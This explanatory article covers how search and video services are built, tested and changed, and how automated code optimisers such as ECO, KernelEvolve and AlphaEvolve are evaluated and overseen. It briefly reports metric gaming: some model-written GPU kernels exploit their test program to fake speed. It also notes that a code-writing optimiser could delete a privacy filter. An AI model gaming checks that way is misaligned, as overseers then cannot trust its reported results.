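# Automated optimisation of the code behind search, video recommendation and other large online services, and how it is overseen

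## How large online services are built, changed and measured

A web search engine or a video site consists of thousands of programs running on servers in many data centres, and the company that owns it changes those programs every day. Engineers used to write nearly all of these changes. Companies now also use program optimisers, automated systems that propose changes to a program, score them and keep the best. Most use a language model to write the new code. Some only make existing code more efficient, while others redesign the model that picks the next video or edit the objective used to train it. Most published figures on these systems come from the companies that built them, and outsiders can seldom check the figures.

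### The path of one request

*Meta's Hyperscale Infrastructure* describes how Meta's products handle a user's request, such as the one sent when someone opens a video app on a phone. The request first reaches a nearby edge site, a small data centre that can return a stored picture or clip straight away. Requests for personalised content, such as a feed, are forwarded over Meta's private network to one of the company's tens of data-centre regions, each with up to a million servers. There, a load balancer sends the request to a machine that runs front-end code. That code calls some of the roughly 10,000 back-end services, some of which call a machine-learning model for recommendations.

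The model that best predicts a user's reactions is too slow to run on every video in the catalogue, so the service selects videos in stages. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) describes two stages, in which one model retrieves candidates and another ranks them. On a Meta video platform described in *RADAR* (Jaspal, Dang and Ramineni, 2025), a light retrieval model cuts billions of videos to about a thousand, a pre-ranking model cuts these to the low hundreds, and a much larger model ranks those that remain. Search engines have catalogues of similar or greater size. Google's *Systems and processes designed to surface useful information* puts the company's index at hundreds of billions of web pages.

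Retrieval has to use little computation. In the common two-tower design, one neural network turns the user into a list of numbers and another does the same for each video, so matching a user to a video takes one simple multiplication of the two lists. Jaspal and colleagues found that a two-tower model placed only 8.1% of the videos users had engaged with among its top 200. They then ran the full ranking model during off-peak hours on a pool of candidates fifty times larger and stored the best 200 for each user. The share rose to 16.5%, and in a two-week live test Meta's main engagement measure rose by 0.8%.

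A ranking model is a learned model that orders search results, videos or advertisements for a user. *Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes how large video services usually do this. One model makes several predictions about how the user will respond to each candidate, such as the chance of a click and the watch time after it. A second step combines these predictions into one score, often a weighted sum $\sum_i w_i s_i$, where $s_i$ is the $i$-th prediction and $w_i$ its weight. A last step adjusts the order for other aims, such as variety.

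Ranking and retrieval models learn to maximise a training objective, which includes the reward or label on each training example. *PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model to generate the identifiers of videos that YouTube users had clicked, and used a handcrafted reward to determine how often each click entered the training data. With a different reward, the same network would learn to recommend different videos.

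The stages are becoming less distinct. PLUM now retrieves videos in production at YouTube. LinkedIn's *Connected Content Retriever* (2026) scores tens of thousands of candidates with a learned model in the roughly 120 milliseconds allowed for retrieval. Baidu has used *UNIQUE* (2026), a combined retrieval and ranking system, for retrieval in its main app since January 2026. Even within one stage, a single experiment on a video retrieval model involves the training data, the published index of candidates, the serving configuration and the replay of past requests, according to *Verify, Don't Trust* (2026).

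### The path of one change

Suppose an engineer suspects that the app neglects new uploads, so she adds a term for a video's age to the ranking formula. She runs automated tests to catch crashes and wrong outputs, then tries the new formula on stored logs. This gives her a proxy metric, a quick measurement that stands in for the outcome she wants. A typical one is prediction error on last week's clicks.

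Next, a colleague reviews the code. *Modern Code Review*, a study of the practice at Google, calls such review the norm in both open-source and industrial projects. In the process that Google's *Critique* describes, reviewers comment and the author uploads new versions until the reviewers mark the change "looks good to me". Google requires at least one such mark by default, and a change needs approval on three counts, including correctness and comprehensibility. Lin, Maas and colleagues (2025), in *ECO*, which describes an optimiser that speeds up Google's existing code, report that the company requires human review of every change, including those that AI wrote.

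After review, a company releases new code to a small share of traffic before everyone gets it. This is called a canary release, and Google's *Canarying Releases* defines canarying as a partial deployment of a change for a limited time, together with its evaluation. If errors or delays increase, engineers or an automatic system return the service to its previous version, which is called a rollback. Much of this is already automated. According to *Meta's Hyperscale Infrastructure*, 97% of Meta's services deploy new code with no manual step, 55% deploy every change as soon as it passes automated tests, and the front-end code gets a new version every three hours. Frequent updates raise the risk of outages, so Meta invests heavily in staged rollouts and health checks, according to the same article.

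A canary release can show that the age term breaks nothing, but finding out whether it helps takes an A/B test, a live experiment that assigns users at random to the old or the changed version. According to *Canary Release*, an article on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, a canary release takes minutes or hours, while an A/B test takes days. A/B tests take longer partly because the effects they measure are often tiny. When Wu and colleagues replaced YouTube's older ranking formula with a learned one, their measure of long-term satisfaction rose by 0.21%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04% to 0.38%. YouTube launched the change, although even at its scale the test left open whether the gain was substantial or close to zero.

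Companies track several measures in such a test. The north-star metric is the live measure a company uses to judge whether the service has improved. A guardrail metric is one that a change must not worsen beyond a set limit. The age term might raise satisfaction and still fail if it made the app respond too slowly. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that redesign ranking models at YouTube, and includes a guardrail that allows one unnamed measure to rise by at most 1%.

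One measure can also improve while another gets worse. Wang and colleagues point out that a model may do better on a poorly defined reward while users become less satisfied. Metric gaming, which many papers call reward hacking, means raising a score without making the improvement it should measure.

Web search has the clearest figures on how often services are tested and changed. Google's *Improving Search with rigorous testing* lists 719,326 search quality tests, 124,942 side-by-side comparisons by outside raters, 16,871 live experiments and 4,781 launches in 2023. The live experiments usually began with 0.1% of people. Google's John Mueller expected similar numbers for 2024, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Says They Launch Thousands Of Updates Every Year*. One change can go through many tests, so dividing launches by tests does not give a success rate. Engineers and data scientists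 decide on each launch, and lawyers and privacy staff also review it.

After launching changes, a company can keep some users on an older version for a long time. Comparing this "holdback group" with everyone else measures the combined effect of many changes. A hundred launches that each gained 0.1% in separate tests may well add up to less than 10%.

### What a program optimiser does

A program optimiser takes over the proposing and much of the testing. It searches for

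$$p^* = \arg\max_{p \in P} S(p) \quad \text{subject to} \quad g_j(p) \le c_j, \quad j = 1, \dots, m.$$

$P$ is the set of programs the optimiser can write, and $S(p)$ is the score of program $p$. Each $g_j(p)$ measures a resource use or a harm, such as memory use or the number of wrong outputs, and $c_j$ is its limit. Nobody can list every program in $P$, so the optimiser samples from it and learns from the results.

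The search begins with a starting program, usually the code already in use. A generator, today mostly a language model, writes a changed version. The evaluator, which is code or another procedure, runs that version and returns its score and any broken constraints. A selection rule picks the programs to develop further. A memory stores the code and results of past trials so that the next prompt to the language model can include them. *Progress over Points* (2025) names nearly the same parts: a database, a sampler, an evaluator and a language model. In *EvoMaestro* (2026), the generator either proposes an edit to one earlier program (a mutation) or combines ideas from several (a crossover). Programs with higher scores are more likely to be used as parents for new versions.

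Developers can shrink $P$ on purpose. *EvoRank* (2026), a system that evolves ranking pipelines, lets the language model edit only marked blocks of a file. It also scores each program on three objectives and keeps the programs with the best available trade-offs, because a single $S(p)$ would not show which objectives a program does worse on in exchange for gains on others.

A toy example with invented numbers illustrates the constraints. The program must return the ten best videos from 1,000 candidates, which arrive roughly in order of quality. The score $S(p)$ is the negative of the running time, so faster programs score higher. The only constraint is that a program must return the same ten videos as the starting program on all 500 test requests.

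| Program | Method | Time per request | Test requests with a different answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (starting program) | Sort all 1,000 and take the first ten | 4.0 ms | 0 |
| B | Go through the list once, keeping the best ten so far | 1.5 ms | 0 |
| C | Sort only the first 200 and take the first ten | 0.7 ms | 37 |

C has the highest score but breaks the constraint, so the optimiser selects B. The memory keeps C together with the reason it failed, which may steer the generator away from the same shortcut. If the developer had drawn the 500 requests only from users with ordinary tastes, whose ten best videos are always among the first 200, C would have passed every test and won. Users with unusual tastes would then have received worse lists, even though the search had worked as designed.

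### Four kinds of change

How hard it is to write a good evaluator depends on what a change may alter.

1. Running cost only. A behaviour-preserving change should alter a program's cost but not its results, as B does in the table and as the ECO system of Lin and colleagues aims to do in Google's code. The developer can compare old and new outputs on the same inputs, although no finite set of tests covers every input.
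2. The decisions of an infrastructure algorithm, for example which server gets which job. AlphaEvolve, a program optimiser from Google DeepMind, searches for algorithms of this sort. Checking is harder because the new decisions ought to differ from the old ones, so the developer has to judge their consequences under a realistic workload.
3. The ranking model. Checking is harder again because the consequences now include how people behave, and stored logs mostly record their reactions to what the old model showed them.
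4. The training objective. Here the change moves the yardstick itself: as Wang and colleagues note, a model that learns only from clicks will show a lower error than one that learns from clicks and satisfaction, simply because its task is easier.

### From compiler tuning to written code

Automatic optimisation is much older than language models. Compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions, have long rewritten code to make it faster, and compiler tuning searches for the best compiler settings. However, a compiler may make only provably correct changes. It cannot replace a sorted table with a faster unsorted one, for example, even if the programmer knows that nobody needs the order. Lin and colleagues also found rule-based tools too narrow. Clang-Tidy, a checker for C++, can suggest reserving memory for a list filled by one simple loop, but it misses lists filled by several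 loops or branches.

Machine learning brought the search for good hyperparameters, the settings that developers fix before training, such as the learning rate. Bayesian optimisation, a standard method, uses past trials to estimate how the score depends on the settings, then chooses the next trial based on that estimate. YouTube tuned its ranking formula this way until the system of Wu and colleagues replaced it. They observe that the search typically becomes more complex with each added setting, which makes it hard to introduce new signals or objectives. Neural architecture search applied the same idea to the structure of a network, which it assembled from a set of operations that engineers had written beforehand.

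A hyperparameter search can find better weights for the weighted sum $\sum_i w_i s_i$, but it cannot discover that the formula needs a term for a video's age, or that two predictions should be multiplied, unless an engineer has already included that option. Wang and colleagues describe a similar limit in architecture search, which could select or recombine predefined components but could not invent a new module or rewrite code to remove a bottleneck.

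*EvolveSignal* (2025), which evolves programs for traffic lights, similarly contrasts language models with conventional evolutionary search, which it describes as mutating only parameter values. This is slightly oversimplified, since genetic programming has evolved whole programs through random edits since the early 1990s. The larger difference is probably the quality of the edits. A language model can read a program, guess what slows it down and change that part, whereas a random edit to production code will usually break it.

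The older methods also protected developers by limiting what could be changed. A generator that writes code can delete a privacy filter if the filter is in a file it may edit, which a search over learning rates cannot do. Frozen regions like those in *EvoRank* restore only part of this protection.

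## Making existing code faster without changing its results

A developer can also restrict a program optimiser to changes that keep the program's results the same. Google and Meta both run such optimisers in production. How much people can trust them depends on what "the same results" means and how well the available checks can confirm it.

### What counts as the same result

Let $f$ be the existing function, $f'$ the faster one and $X$ the set of permitted inputs, meaning those that the rest of the program can actually pass to it. The change preserves behaviour if

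$$f'(x) = f(x) \quad \text{for every } x \in X.$$

If the function also alters stored data, the altered data count as part of its output. Ye, Ghai and colleagues use essentially this definition in *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026), where they ask language models for faster functions with proofs attached.

The definition is harder to apply than it looks, even to a sum. Computers store floating-point numbers to a limited number of digits, about 16 in the common double-precision format, and round after every operation. The order of the operations therefore matters. $(10^{16} + 1) - 10^{16}$ comes out as 0, because $10^{16} + 1$ rounds back to $10^{16}$, while $(10^{16} - 10^{16}) + 1$ comes out as 1. Graphics processors get much of their speed from adding numbers in parallel, which changes the order, so a faster version of a ranking model will rarely match the old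 one to the last digit. Developers usually accept a small difference instead:

$$|f'(x) - f(x)| \le a + r\,|f(x)|,$$

where $a$ and $r$ are small constants. As Ye and colleagues point out, any rule weaker than equality carries a risk, since a loose one lets a rewrite drop behaviour that other code relies on. In a ranking service, two videos with almost equal scores can swap places even though both scores stay within the tolerance.

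Speed can change what a user sees. Suppose a video service waits 100 milliseconds for its ranking model and shows a generic list of popular videos if no answer arrives. If optimisation cuts a request from 105 milliseconds to 95, the user gets a personalised list instead. The page changes even though $f'$ returns exactly what $f$ returned. This is probably an improvement, but a developer who expects an A/B test to show no difference will be surprised.

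ECO, Google's optimiser for existing code, edited a function that counts how often each name has appeared and notes whether the name is new. The function keeps its counts in a map, a table that stores a value under each key. The old code looked the name up to see whether it was there, then looked it up again to store a 1 or add 1 to the count. ECO's version looks the name up once, adds 1 to the value, and treats the name as new if the result is 1. This works only because a C++ map creates a missing entry on access and sets an integer entry to zero. Lin and colleagues note that the edit is not sound in general.

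The edit also requires that no name already in the map has a count of zero. If another part of the program could lower a count to zero and leave the entry in place, the old code would treat that name as known and the new code would treat it as new. The edit therefore preserves behaviour on a set $X$ that is not defined in the function, and a reviewer has to look elsewhere in the program to find it.

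The same zero causes an error in a similar edit. Some code stores a value $v$ if the key is missing, and otherwise stores the smaller of $v$ and the existing value. A rewrite that always stores the smaller of the two compares the first $v$ with a newly created zero, so a first value of 7 is stored as 0. Lin and colleagues list this among the mistakes ECO made.

### Earlier systems that chose among safe options

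Older learned optimisers avoided most of these problems because they had less freedom. MLGO, a framework that Google researchers published in 2021 for the open-source compiler LLVM, trained a model to decide when to "inline" a function, which means copying its code into the place that calls it. Inlining can make a program larger or smaller but doesn't change what it computes, so a bad model wastes space or time without breaking the program.

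AlphaDev, a 2023 system from Google DeepMind, used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error guided by rewards, to assemble machine instructions into faster routines for sorting very short lists. Some of these routines became part of LLVM's C++ library. AlphaDev could write incorrect programs, but the task was small enough to test completely. The behaviour of a routine that only compares and moves its inputs depends only on their order, and three numbers have 13 possible orders, counting ties, while five have 541. Functions in a search engine can receive a practically unlimited variety of inputs, so they cannot be tested exhaustively.

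### How ECO finds and makes an edit

ECO draws on performance fixes that Google's engineers have already made. Its developers searched decades of commits (saved code changes) for signs of performance work, such as "speed up" or benchmark results in the commit message, and also went through internal newsletters that publicise efficiency gains. They found about 55,000 commits and, with the help of human experts, grouped them into anti-patterns, which are wasteful habits that each have a usual fix. Three anti-patterns recur throughout the evaluation: copying an object where a reference would do (copy edits), looking up the same key twice (map edits), and letting a list grow piece by piece when the program could reserve the memory in advance (vector edits).

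Running a language model over billions of lines of code would be expensive and would give reviewers too many weak suggestions, so ECO next looks for functions that use a lot of processor time. A profiler samples the programs running across Google's data centres and records which function each one is executing. The raw samples are misleading because many of them land in shared library routines that experts have already tuned. ECO therefore adds the time spent in a shared routine to the application function that called it. It also moves small amounts of processor time up the chain of callers until it reaches a function responsible for at least 0.1% of the program's processor cycles. It stops before the total exceeds 25%, because a function covering that much of the program would be too broad to show what needs optimising. This leaves more than ten million candidate functions.

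ECO matches candidates with anti-patterns using an encoder model, which turns each function into a list of numbers so that similar code gets similar lists. For each past example, ECO retrieves the 500 functions with the most similar lists and can then re-rank them by text, data types and control flow. In a test on 1,803 functions, the best encoder scored 0.20 on a standard retrieval measure for the top five results, compared with 0.07 for a method that counts words.

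A fine-tuned language model then writes the edit. Engineers may give it only an instruction, add examples of the fix, ask it to reason step by step, or let it run commands and read the output before editing. Lin and colleagues found no clear rule for which method works best, and engineers choose case by case.

Google's systems find and run every test that the edit could affect. If the code fails to build or a test fails, ECO attempts a repair and drops the edit if that fails. Because tests cover code imperfectly and most do not measure speed, the model also reviews its own edit against a checklist. For an edit that reserves space for a list, the questions include whether the list's final size is known in advance and whether elements are added only under some condition. In one published example, the edited function collected file paths for a list of names and reserved space for every name.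 The model's review described this as a reasonable optimisation but still gave the answer "No", because some names might have no path. The checklist would have stopped an edit that was probably useful. These questions protect efficiency more than correctness, since reserving too much space wastes memory without changing any result.

An edit that passes goes to the code's owners, who make the final decision. Lin and colleagues call the extra load on reviewers negligible. After release, the profiler tracks how many running programs contain the edit and whether their resource use has changed. This takes some care because services adopt new code gradually and on different schedules. Alerts notify the ECO team if an edited function starts using more resources.

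### ECO's record

By its developers' count, ECO has contributed over 6,400 commits to Google's production code. These changed more than 25,000 lines and saved the equivalent of several hundred thousand normalised cores, a unit that corrects for differences between processors. The language model costs little by comparison, as Lin and colleagues estimate that generating 10,000 commits would cost $3,000 at the prices of a recent Gemini model, excluding the cost of review by engineers.

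More than 99.5% of the commits needed no rollback. This is a good result, but it reflects only the faults that somebody detected. ECO's monitoring measures resource use, so it would detect a function that became slower but not one that began to mislabel a name once in a million calls, which other checks would have to catch. An engineer who finds the error months later may also fix it with a new commit, which does not count as a rollback. Lin and colleagues write that their process catches incorrect changes before submission, but the rollback rate is not strong enough evidence for that claim. They also give no rate for similar edits by people, so it is hard to say whether 99.5% is better or worse than usual.

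The study of how engineers received the edits is more informative. It followed copy, map and vector edits through testing and review:

| Outcome | Copy edits | Map edits | Vector edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved without discussion | 40.0% | 4.9% | 40.9% |
| Submitted after discussion | 6.6% | 10.5% | 16.0% |
| Rejected during automated validation | 16.1% | 37.4% | 20.1% |
| Rejected by reviewers | 35.8% | 46.6% | 22.9% |
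| Submitted, later rolled back | 0.14% | 0.12% | 0.16% |

The few remaining edits failed for other reasons, such as conflicts with newer code. Only about 15% of map edits reached production, which is consistent with how subtle the example above is. The last row gives rollbacks as a share of all generated edits, and the rates are similar for all three types. As a share of submitted edits, the rollback rate is about 0.8% for map edits and 0.3% for the other two types. These percentages are based on a handful of commits, so the difference could be due to chance.

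Reviewers rejected some edits because the edits were wrong, and others because they disliked the style, wanted the code left alone or were themselves mistaken. One reviewer turned down an edit that reserved space for two elements, although a later line in the same code required the list to have exactly two. In another case, ECO had correctly removed a double lookup, but the reviewer asked for the C++ function `try_emplace` instead, which inserts an entry only if the key is missing. The revised code built a new object on every call, before the function checked the key, and usually threw it away. Processor use rose sharply and the team reverted the change. ECO's statistics include the rollback, even though a person introduced the fault.

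Lin and colleagues also compared the model with an expert on three small C++ benchmarks written for the purpose. The expert made the copy benchmark 3.59 times as fast, the map benchmark 1.22 times and the vector benchmark 1.82 times. The model made five attempts with each style of prompt. Across these styles, its median speedups were 1.00 to 1.01 for copy, 1.00 to 1.06 for map and 0.99 to 1.22 for vector. The worst vector edits ran at 3% of the original speed. One copy edit reached a speedup of 5.90, but the benchmark accepted any edit that compiled, so this result does not show that the faster program still did the same job.

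ECO cannot test several versions of an edit in production, so it has to pick one beforehand. Lin and colleagues tested a simple rule for this, choosing the edit that changes the code least. On these benchmarks, the rule avoided every large slowdown but also missed the 5.90 speedup.

A larger assessment used 48 real performance commits that the model had not seen in training. Four styles of prompt and five attempts each gave 960 edits, and human experts scored each one 1 if it was correct and made the code faster, 0.5 if this was partly true and 0 if not. The average scores were 0.53 for plain instructions, 0.51 for prompts that let the model run commands, 0.40 for prompts with examples and 0.34 for step-by-step reasoning. An automatic measure of similarity to the engineers' own commits scored all four styles between 0.95 and 0.97. The scores were so close because one missing character can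 make an edit wrong while hardly changing its similarity, and pointlessly renaming variables also barely lowers the score.

All these evaluations used Gemini Pro 1.0, a model from December 2023, so they are weak evidence of what current models can do. Google has since moved ECO to newer models. But ECO has already fixed many of the simple cases, and the remaining ones are larger restructurings, sometimes across more than five files. In these, code that looks suitable for optimisation more often turns out to be unsuitable.

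### KernelEvolve

Meta's KernelEvolve writes whole kernels, the small programs that carry out one operation of a model on a particular chip, whereas ECO makes small edits to ordinary code. Every combination of operation and chip needs its own kernel, and an expert takes two to eight weeks to write one, according to *KernelEvolve* (2025), a paper by Meta's engineers. Some of these operations only prepare the input data, for example by shortening a user's list of past events. If a chip has no kernel for such a step, other machines have to do it. For one production model, Meta found that moving the preparation to separate servers raised the time within which 99% of requests finish from 61 to 97 milliseconds.

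An engineer gives KernelEvolve an operation, a chip and a performance goal. KernelEvolve stores every attempt as a node in a tree, linked to the attempt it was based on. It selects a promising node and gives a language model the code, any error messages, measurements of where the code spends its time and the relevant documentation for the chip. The model writes a new kernel, which becomes a new node. KernelEvolve can select nodes greedily, always taking the fastest correct kernel so far. It can also use Monte Carlo tree search, which reserves some attempts for less explored branches, or an evolutionary method that combines several kernels. The documentation matters most for MTIA, Meta's own chip, because public language models were trained on hardly any code for it.

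The score of a kernel $v$ is its speed relative to a standard version in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library:

$$F(v) = \begin{cases} t_{\text{PyTorch}} / t_v & \text{if } v \text{ passes the correctness checks,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A fast but wrong kernel therefore scores no better than one that crashes. The score depends on checks that run the kernel and the PyTorch version on the same inputs and compare the outputs. Each file the language model generates contains the kernel, the PyTorch version and the code that produces the test inputs, so the model writes part of its own test. The published template draws random square matrices in four sizes. Meta's rules forbid incomplete test coverage and kernels that merely call a ready-made library.

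Meta's engineering blog describes the comparison as bitwise, which would mean the results are identical to the last digit. *KernelEvolve* refers to numerical accuracy, which normally means the results agree within a tolerance. A tolerance is more plausible for kernels that reorder sums.

Meta reports that individual kernels generated by KernelEvolve ran between 1.25 and 17 times as fast as their PyTorch versions. Whole models gained less, because a kernel accounts for only part of the running time. Meta reports over 60% more inference throughput for its Andromeda advertising model on NVIDIA chips, and over 25% more training throughput for another advertising model on MTIA. The Andromeda gain is more impressive because that model already used highly optimised kernels. Meta also reports that KernelEvolve passed all 250 problems of KernelBench, a public benchmark from Stanford, and all 480 combinations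 of 160 operations and three hardware platforms.

### Tests, comparisons and proofs

How much a passed test shows about a kernel depends on how strict the test is. *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) describes the usual test as a few random inputs of one fixed size, with a tolerance. It applied twelve stricter checks to a public collection of machine-written kernels that the original system had already accepted, and found that 39.5% were broken in ways that no tolerance could justify. Some model-written kernels also exploit the test program to fake their speed, a form of metric gaming. These were not Meta's kernels, and KernelEvolve tests more than one size, so the 39.5% figure does not apply to it, but the result suggests that kernels reported as "100% correct" could still fail stricter tests.

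Developers have three main ways to check that a rewrite preserves behaviour:

| Method | What it does | What a pass establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | Run the new code on chosen inputs and compare with expected results | The chosen cases still work |
| Differential testing | Run old and new code on the same inputs and compare everything observable | The two versions agree on every input tried |
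| Formal equivalence proof | Derive $f'(x) = f(x)$ by logic, with a program checking each step | The two versions agree on all permitted inputs, within the mathematical model of the program |

Differential testing has a large practical advantage over unit testing because the old program supplies the right answers, so nobody has to work them out. The developer can replay as many recorded requests as the budget allows, but the tests can still miss rare differences. If two versions disagree on a share $\varepsilon$ of requests, they will agree on all $n$ requests drawn at random from real traffic with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. If a difference affects one request in a million, 100,000 tests will miss it about 90% of the time. With such a difference, a service that handles a billion requests a day would return a thousand changed answers daily.

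Inputs chosen to cause trouble are better at exposing errors than random ones. Ye and colleagues tested extensively with such inputs because they needed real programs in Lean, a language in which one can both run code and prove things about it. Their agents translated 40 programs from C, C++, Go and Rust, and a tool compared each translation with its original on output, exit status, changes to files and whether the program timed out. Other agents searched for inputs on which rival translations disagreed, and another tool planted faults in the code to check whether the tests detected them. The translations still failed about 12% of a hidden set of tests that the originals passed. Translating a whole program is much harder than speeding up one function, so this figure does not estimate how often optimisations go wrong. But the agents missed many rare options and malformed inputs even though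 they had deliberately searched for them.

If a proof shows that two functions are equal, it doesn't matter how many tests they were run on. In the main experiment of Ye and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol received a function and had to return a faster one together with a proof that the two are equal. Lean checks the proof mechanically, so nobody has to trust the model. One of the functions finds the longest increasing subsequence of a list by trying both to take and to skip each element, which can mean $2^n$ combinations for $n$ elements. The model replaced this with a table that needs about $n^2$ steps, and the new function ran over 4,000 times faster. The table is a textbook method, so finding it was easier than writing the proof, which needed a lemma connecting every query to the table with the matching call of the old function.

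The model produced faster versions, with proofs, of 156 of 189 such functions, but the median speedup over all 189 was only 1.12 times. For 17 of the translated programs it produced 92 proved rewrites, which made the functions 1.86 times as fast on average and the programs 1.12 times as fast. The optimised programs were still almost seven times slower than the C, C++, Go and Rust originals, because translating them to Lean had slowed them far more than the optimiser sped them up, so nobody would deploy them as they are. But the experiment shows that a current model can write the proofs, which until recently took so much expert labour that developers reserved them for critical code such as cryptography.

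The proof in this experiment did not cover input and output or programs that run several tasks at once, and it relied on Lean's compiler being correct. It also did not cover running time, so it does not apply to the request that no longer times out. If an edit is valid only under a condition, somebody has to state that condition. For ECO's map edit, the developer would prove that the two versions give the same result whenever the stored count for the name is not zero. Ye and colleagues suggest that a program can test such a condition as it runs and fall back on the old code if the test fails. Here the test would need the kind of extra lookup that the edit was meant to remove, so the developer would instead have to prove that the rest of the program never stores a zero.

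Other researchers check code in the languages that companies already use. *VecTrans* (2025) runs unit tests on a model's rewrite and then passes it to Alive2, an automatic checker for LLVM's internal code. Alive2 can find the two versions equivalent or different, but it can also time out or fail with an error, and it follows loops only up to a fixed number of rounds. According to Ye and colleagues, it accepted 38.2% of the test programs of another system, LLM-Vectorizer, though a rewrite it does not accept may still be correct. Adding a language model as a judge does not solve this, since a compiler that combined such a judge with a formal checker had a reported false-acceptance rate of 33.8%.

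*Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) presents Volta, described there as the first equivalence checker for GPU kernels. Volta has verified convolutions, matrix multiplications and attention mechanisms, including versions that language models had optimised. The paper shows that Volta never approves two kernels that differ under its rules, and that it can settle every case within a defined class of kernels. Another tool, ProofWright, proves that a kernel uses memory and parallel threads safely. According to *LARK* (2026), however, ProofWright can prove equivalence only for kernels that process each element separately, and it needs manual preparation for every kernel.

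Rounding also causes problems for proofs. A checker that treats numbers as exact will calculate that both sums from the start of this section equal 1 and approve the swap, although a real chip returns 0 for one of them. *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (2026) found errors in model-written kernels that both ordinary tests and proofs over exact numbers had missed. In its system, one agent writes the kernel and another proves it equivalent to the PyTorch version, taking floating-point arithmetic into account.

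Strict checking may also lead an optimiser to make too few changes. *Verified Learning for Compiler Optimization* (2026) trained a language model to delay computations until a program needs their results, subject to formal checks, and compared it with Wyvern, a conventional tool for this task. The model mostly made the same changes as Wyvern or fewer. Its programs took 97% longer to run than Wyvern's on average, and only 9.8% of them ran faster. *Verified Learning for Compiler Optimization* counts making fewer changes as a lower risk of regressions, which is true, but an optimiser could lower that risk further by making no changes. The results of Ye and colleagues suggest that a stronger model can make more ambitious changes under the same kind of constraint, though the tasks were quite different.

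*The New Compiler Stack* (2026), a survey of language models in compilers, still describes formal verification of every transformation at scale as a resource-intensive and open problem. The safeguards Google and Meta describe for their deployed optimisers are tests and measurements, plus human review for ECO. Proofs will probably be used first for small functions that take up a lot of computing time and don't read files or call other services, since existing tools can already handle many of those.

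## Evolving new algorithms for data centres and databases

Google has used AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, to change how its data centres assign jobs and how its Spanner database writes to storage. A new job scheduler is meant to make different decisions from the old one, so comparing their outputs can't show whether the new one is better. Other companies can now run AlphaEvolve on their own code.

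### AlphaEvolve's loop

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop that starts from a seed program. As in EvoRank, the language model may edit only the blocks of code the user has marked. The seed can be crude, with functions that only return a constant, as long as the whole program runs. The user also supplies the evaluator, which returns one or more scores.

To start each round, AlphaEvolve draws a parent program and several other past candidates from its database and puts their code and scores into a prompt, together with instructions. Users can add equations or research papers. The language model can also suggest new instructions, which AlphaEvolve evolves in a separate database.

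The model outputs edits, each containing a passage from the parent program and its replacement. The 2025 version used Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was fast and produced many ideas, and Gemini 2.0 Pro, which was slower and produced fewer but better ones.

AlphaEvolve applies the edits, and the evaluator scores the new program, often in stages. Quick tests come first, and only programs that do well on them go on to longer ones. Scoring one program can take around 100 hours of computing time, spread over many machines. A separate model can grade qualities that are hard to express in a formula, such as simplicity.

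The program and its scores then go into the database, which also determines the next parents. If AlphaEvolve always built on the current best program, it would soon have only variants of one idea. To avoid this, it borrows from two older methods, MAP-Elites and island models. MAP-Elites sorts programs into categories and keeps the best in each. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), the categories can depend on program length or complexity. Island models divide the programs into groups that evolve mostly separately. Both methods let a program with an unusual approach survive for a while even if its score is still mediocre.

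FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's 2023 predecessor, evolved a single function of up to 20 lines and needed millions of samples from its language model. AlphaEvolve can evolve hundreds of lines with thousands of samples. When Novikov and colleagues gave the model the same starting program every time, instead of past candidates from the database, the results became significantly worse. They tested this on only two mathematical problems, so the test doesn't show how much the database matters for infrastructure code.

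### Stranded resources in Google's data centres

Borg, Google's cluster manager, assigns jobs to machines. Every job needs both processor cores and memory, so a machine that has run out of one can't accept more jobs, and whatever it has left of the other is "stranded".

Suppose two empty machines, A and B, each have 10 cores and 40 GB of memory, and three jobs arrive one after another:

| Job | Needs | Rule 1: choose the emptiest machine | Rule 2: match jobs to what is left |
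|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 cores, 8 GB | A | A |
| 2 | 2 cores, 32 GB | B | A |
| 3 | 8 cores, 32 GB | Fits nowhere | B |

Under the first rule, A ends up with 2 cores and 32 GB free, and B with 8 cores and 8 GB. Together they have more than enough for job 3, but neither can run it alone. Under the second rule, jobs 1 and 2 fill A completely and leave B free for job 3.

Borg has to place job 2 without knowing that job 3 will come, so it relies on a heuristic, a rule of thumb that gives each machine a score. AlphaEvolve began with the heuristic already in production and evolved a new one. Let $c$ be the share of a machine's free cores that the job would take, and $m$ the share of its free memory. The new score is

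$$S = -\left(c + m + \frac{m}{c} + \frac{c}{m}\right).$$

Borg sends the job to the machine with the highest score, although it also takes other objectives into account. The two fractions add up to 2, their minimum, when $c = m$, and to more when the job would use up one resource faster than the other. If one share is four times the other, they add up to 4.25, which lowers the score by 2.25 points compared with an even match. Because $c + m$ can never differ by more than 2 between machines, a mismatch this large outweighs any amount of free space. Between machines that match equally well, the one with more room has a smaller $c + m$ and scores higher.

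In the example, job 2 would take all the remaining cores and memory on A, so $c = m = 1$ and the score is $-4$. On B, $c = 0.2$ and $m = 0.8$, which gives $-5.25$. The evolved heuristic therefore assigns job 2 to A, which leaves room for job 3 on B.

Novikov and colleagues scored candidate heuristics in a simulator of Google's data centres, using historical snapshots of workloads and capacity. They then tested the winning heuristic on recent data that the search had not used. It beat the heuristic already in production, and Google rolled it out to all its data centres.

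The heuristic only ranks machines that Borg has already found able to run the job, so it can't send a job to a machine without enough memory. Novikov and colleagues call the resulting decisions "effectively correct by construction". A bad heuristic could still strand a lot of capacity. The simulator has to catch that, but it uses historical snapshots, which can't include a kind of workload Google has never had.

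Novikov and colleagues report that measurements after the rollout confirmed the simulator's results. On average, the heuristic recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources, which would otherwise be stranded. Google DeepMind's post announcing the system, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), gives the same figure for the company's worldwide resources and adds that the heuristic had been in production for over a year.

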